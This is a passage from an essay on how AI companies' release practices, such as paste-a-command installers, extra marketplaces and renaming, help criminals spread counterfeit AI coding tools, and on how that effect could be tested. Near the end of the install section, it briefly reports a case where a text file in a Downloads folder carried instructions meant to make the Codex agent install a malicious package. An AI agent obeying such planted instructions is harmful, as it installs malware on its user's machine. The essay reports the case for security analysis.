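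Adding release channels also gives attackers more places to break in. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace of the AI code editor Cursor. An Anthropic employee said that versions on the company's own channels were not affected. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reports the removal. Because this was a compromised copy of a real product, users who carefully chose the right name would still have been infected.

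A developer can reduce both risks by distributing its software through a few channels it controls and posting a notice that points to them wherever else people are likely to look. The DeepSeek case supports posting these notices, and the Cursor case is a reason not to offer the full software everywhere.

### Official instructions to paste a command

Several AI companies tell users to install software the same way fake guides do, by pasting a command into a terminal. Anthropic's *Terminal guide for new users*, written for people who have never opened a command window, explains how to open one and then gives the instruction "Copy this line, paste it into your terminal". OpenAI starts the installation instructions for Codex, its coding agent, with "Run the following on Mac or Linux", followed by a command to paste. The Windows version of that command also tells PowerShell to ignore its restrictions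 on running scripts. A user who has learned to distrust commands that switch off a protection would therefore distrust OpenAI's real command.

Anthropic moved towards this method recently. In August 2025 it presented npm as the standard way to install Claude Code and the pasted installer as a test version. By July 2026 it listed npm among the "advanced" options. People usually paste the npm command too, but that command names a package in a central catalogue, while the newer one names a web address. If a criminal changes that address, the computer will fetch and run whatever is there.

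The argument against this practice is that it makes a dangerous request look normal. A fake guide for Claude Code needs no false security check, because the real guide makes the same request. The security firm Expel says in *InstallFix: Not the application you were looking for* (2026) that the attack "plays on the official way Claude Code is installed". Fake installation guides accounted for 13% of the malware incidents that Expel saw in March 2026. Within a month, the firm found 46 web pages serving malicious copies of Anthropic's instructions. Expel sees only its own customers, but 13% is a large share for a trick that was named only that month.

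AI companies adopted an existing practice when they began telling users to install software by pasting a command. Push Security lists Homebrew, the Rust programming language and other widely used tools that have long done the same. Experienced programmers like the method because a single line can detect the operating system and fetch the right version. Anthropic's installer then updates the program automatically, so users have less reason to search for a newer version. That matters because several of the fake addresses Push Security lists contain the word "update". Criminals also use pasted commands to imitate products whose developers never taught users to install them that way. For example, Push Security found fake installation pages for Google's NotebookLM, which people normally use in a browser.

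Downloading an installer is not clearly safer than pasting a command, since there are fake download pages for ChatGPT and Claude, but Windows and macOS can at least check an installer before it runs. Expel reports that macOS 26.4 also warns non-developers when they paste a command that may be malicious, but doubts this will be enough because Claude Code is intended for developers.

Since version 2.1.89, Anthropic has published a signed list of the correct hash for each release, which people can use to check its software. The check requires running several more commands, and one of them prints a warning about an untrusted key even when everything is in order. A fake guide could also leave the check out or supply its own key. The list is useful to a company's IT department, but a beginner is unlikely to use it.

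The convenience justifies the practice for programmers, who know what the command does and may install the tool on many machines. It is harder to justify for beginners, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have desktop apps that don't require a command window. Anthropic mentions its app at the top of the beginners' guide, then spends the rest of the page on the command. The guide explains that the installer comes from claude.ai, which gives readers something to check, but doesn't warn them that criminals copy this page.

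A page's address is also a weaker check than it should be. Anthropic serves its installer from claude.ai and OpenAI serves the Codex installer from chatgpt.com, and both companies also host user-made pages on those domains. If they moved those pages to a separate domain, a visitor who saw claude.ai or chatgpt.com could again be fairly sure that the company had written the page. This would help only some visitors, because many never look at the address and others would trust the new domain too.

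Warning people about pasted commands will also help less as AI agents begin to install software for them. The article that describes the Cursor incident also reports an October 2026 case in which a text file in a Downloads folder contained instructions meant to make Codex install a malicious package.

### Testing the causal claim

ChatGPT seems to be a counterexample to the claim that release practices matter. Kaspersky found the ChatGPT name on about half of the AI-themed attacks it detected in early 2026, even though ChatGPT has official apps for phones and computers, a free version, and a name that has hardly changed since 2022. Criminals also made large-scale use of the "Awesome AI Windows Plugin", an invented product with no genuine developer and therefore no release practices.

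Both cases show that criminals don't need a developer's mistake, but they don't show that developers' choices make no difference, because a count of attacks doesn't account for how many people were looking for the product. Suppose a million people search for product A, which has official apps everywhere, and 100 install a counterfeit. Meanwhile, 100,000 people search for product B, which has no official app, and 30 install a counterfeit. Product A has more victims, but each person who searches for product B is three times as likely to install a counterfeit. ChatGPT could similarly have the most fakes because it is the most popular, but a lower risk for each person because the real app is easy to find.

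Popularity also affects developers' choices. Anthropic's lawyers objected to the name Clawd when the program was becoming famous. A company may limit access to a model because too many people want it, or because it is unusually capable, which also attracts publicity. We would therefore expect restricted or hastily renamed products to have more counterfeits even if the restriction or new name itself had no effect.

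The reuse of one loader under many names fits this explanation. So does ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (November 2026), which describes research by the security company Cato Networks into malicious Google ads for Claude Code, Codex and Homebrew. Homebrew has nothing to do with AI, and its developers did not restrict access or change its name. But users install all three by pasting a command, so the case counts against name changes and restricted access as causes, but not against the install instructions.

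A fair test would compare products or periods that are alike except for one release practice. Some comparisons are already possible with real events:

| Practice | Possible comparison | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | OpenClaw's unprepared change of name and its prepared one a few days later | More people had heard of the project by the second change |
| Limiting access | The same product in countries where it is available and countries where it is not, before and after it opens in the second group | Press coverage and the use of security software differ between countries |
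| Leaving out a channel | Open models from equally well-known developers, some with an official GitHub repository on launch day and some without | Developers who publish everywhere may also be quicker to report fakes |
| Pasted commands | Claude Code before and after Anthropic made the pasted installer its standard method, alongside a similar tool that did not change | Claude Code became much more popular over the same months |

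Comparing countries is the most promising approach, because the product, its name and the developer's publicity are the same in each. The outcome should be the number of people who reach a counterfeit per thousand who search for the product. If regional blocks matter, this rate should fall in each country when the product opens there and stay about the same elsewhere. If only popularity matters, the number of victims should rise and fall with the number of searches, but the rate should hardly change.

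Researchers should choose the launches before they look at the outcomes, and include launches that attracted no known fakes. Microsoft is well placed to do this because it runs Bing, makes the security software built into Windows and owns GitHub. It could see how many people searched for a product, how many reached a fake repository and how many of their computers detected malware. The data it has published covers five searches about one model on one day.

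A laboratory study could test the effect of pasted commands more directly. Researchers could ask people with no programming experience to install a tool, half with a pasted command and half with a desktop app. A week later, they could show everyone a harmless imitation of a fake guide and count how many in each group pasted its command. If the first group did so clearly more often, that would support the argument that official instructions teach a dangerous habit. No such experiment on AI tools seems to exist.

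Until someone does this work, the case studies give only a rough ranking. OpenClaw's lost usernames are the clearest harm from a release practice, because scammers could not have taken the names if the project had kept them. The missing DeepSeek repository probably sent some people to the fake one. Official instructions that have users paste commands probably make fake guides more convincing, and they affect more people than the other two practices. The evidence that access limits increase the total number of victims is weaker, except for regional blocks, because criminals also imitate free and unrestricted products.

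### Whether developers should be the ones to act

Many people would say that criminals are to blame for these scams and that platforms are best placed to stop them. There is good evidence for the second point. According to 404 Media, Google removed the ad for the fake Claude plugin page and suspended the advertiser's account after a reader reported the page. Anthropic did not sell the ad and could not have removed it.

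The ads that Cato Networks found ran in the names of real businesses unconnected with software, including a nutrition company, which suggests that criminals had taken over their advertising accounts. One ad for Codex still contained fragments of text about health products. Google could check for accounts that suddenly start advertising something unrelated, which would protect people searching for Claude Code, Codex and Homebrew at once. It is also fairer to expect this of Google than of Steinberger, who started OpenClaw as a weekend project. Google had not solved the problem by October, when Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* that fake Claude Code pages were still reaching Mac users this way, nearly a year after the fake Atlas ads that Graphika described.

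The division between developers and platforms doesn't hold for the largest AI companies, which are both. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* described another false guide for Claude Code, posted at a genuine claude.ai sharing address and promoted by a Google ad. Anthropic hosted the guide, although it may have gone up before the protections the company had promised for its sharing feature. OpenAI is in the same position when somebody builds a fake model on ChatGPT.

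Google develops AI products, runs a search engine and sells ads, so no other company is better placed to stop counterfeits of Gemini from appearing in Google searches. It has acted against fake ads but continues to rename its own products.
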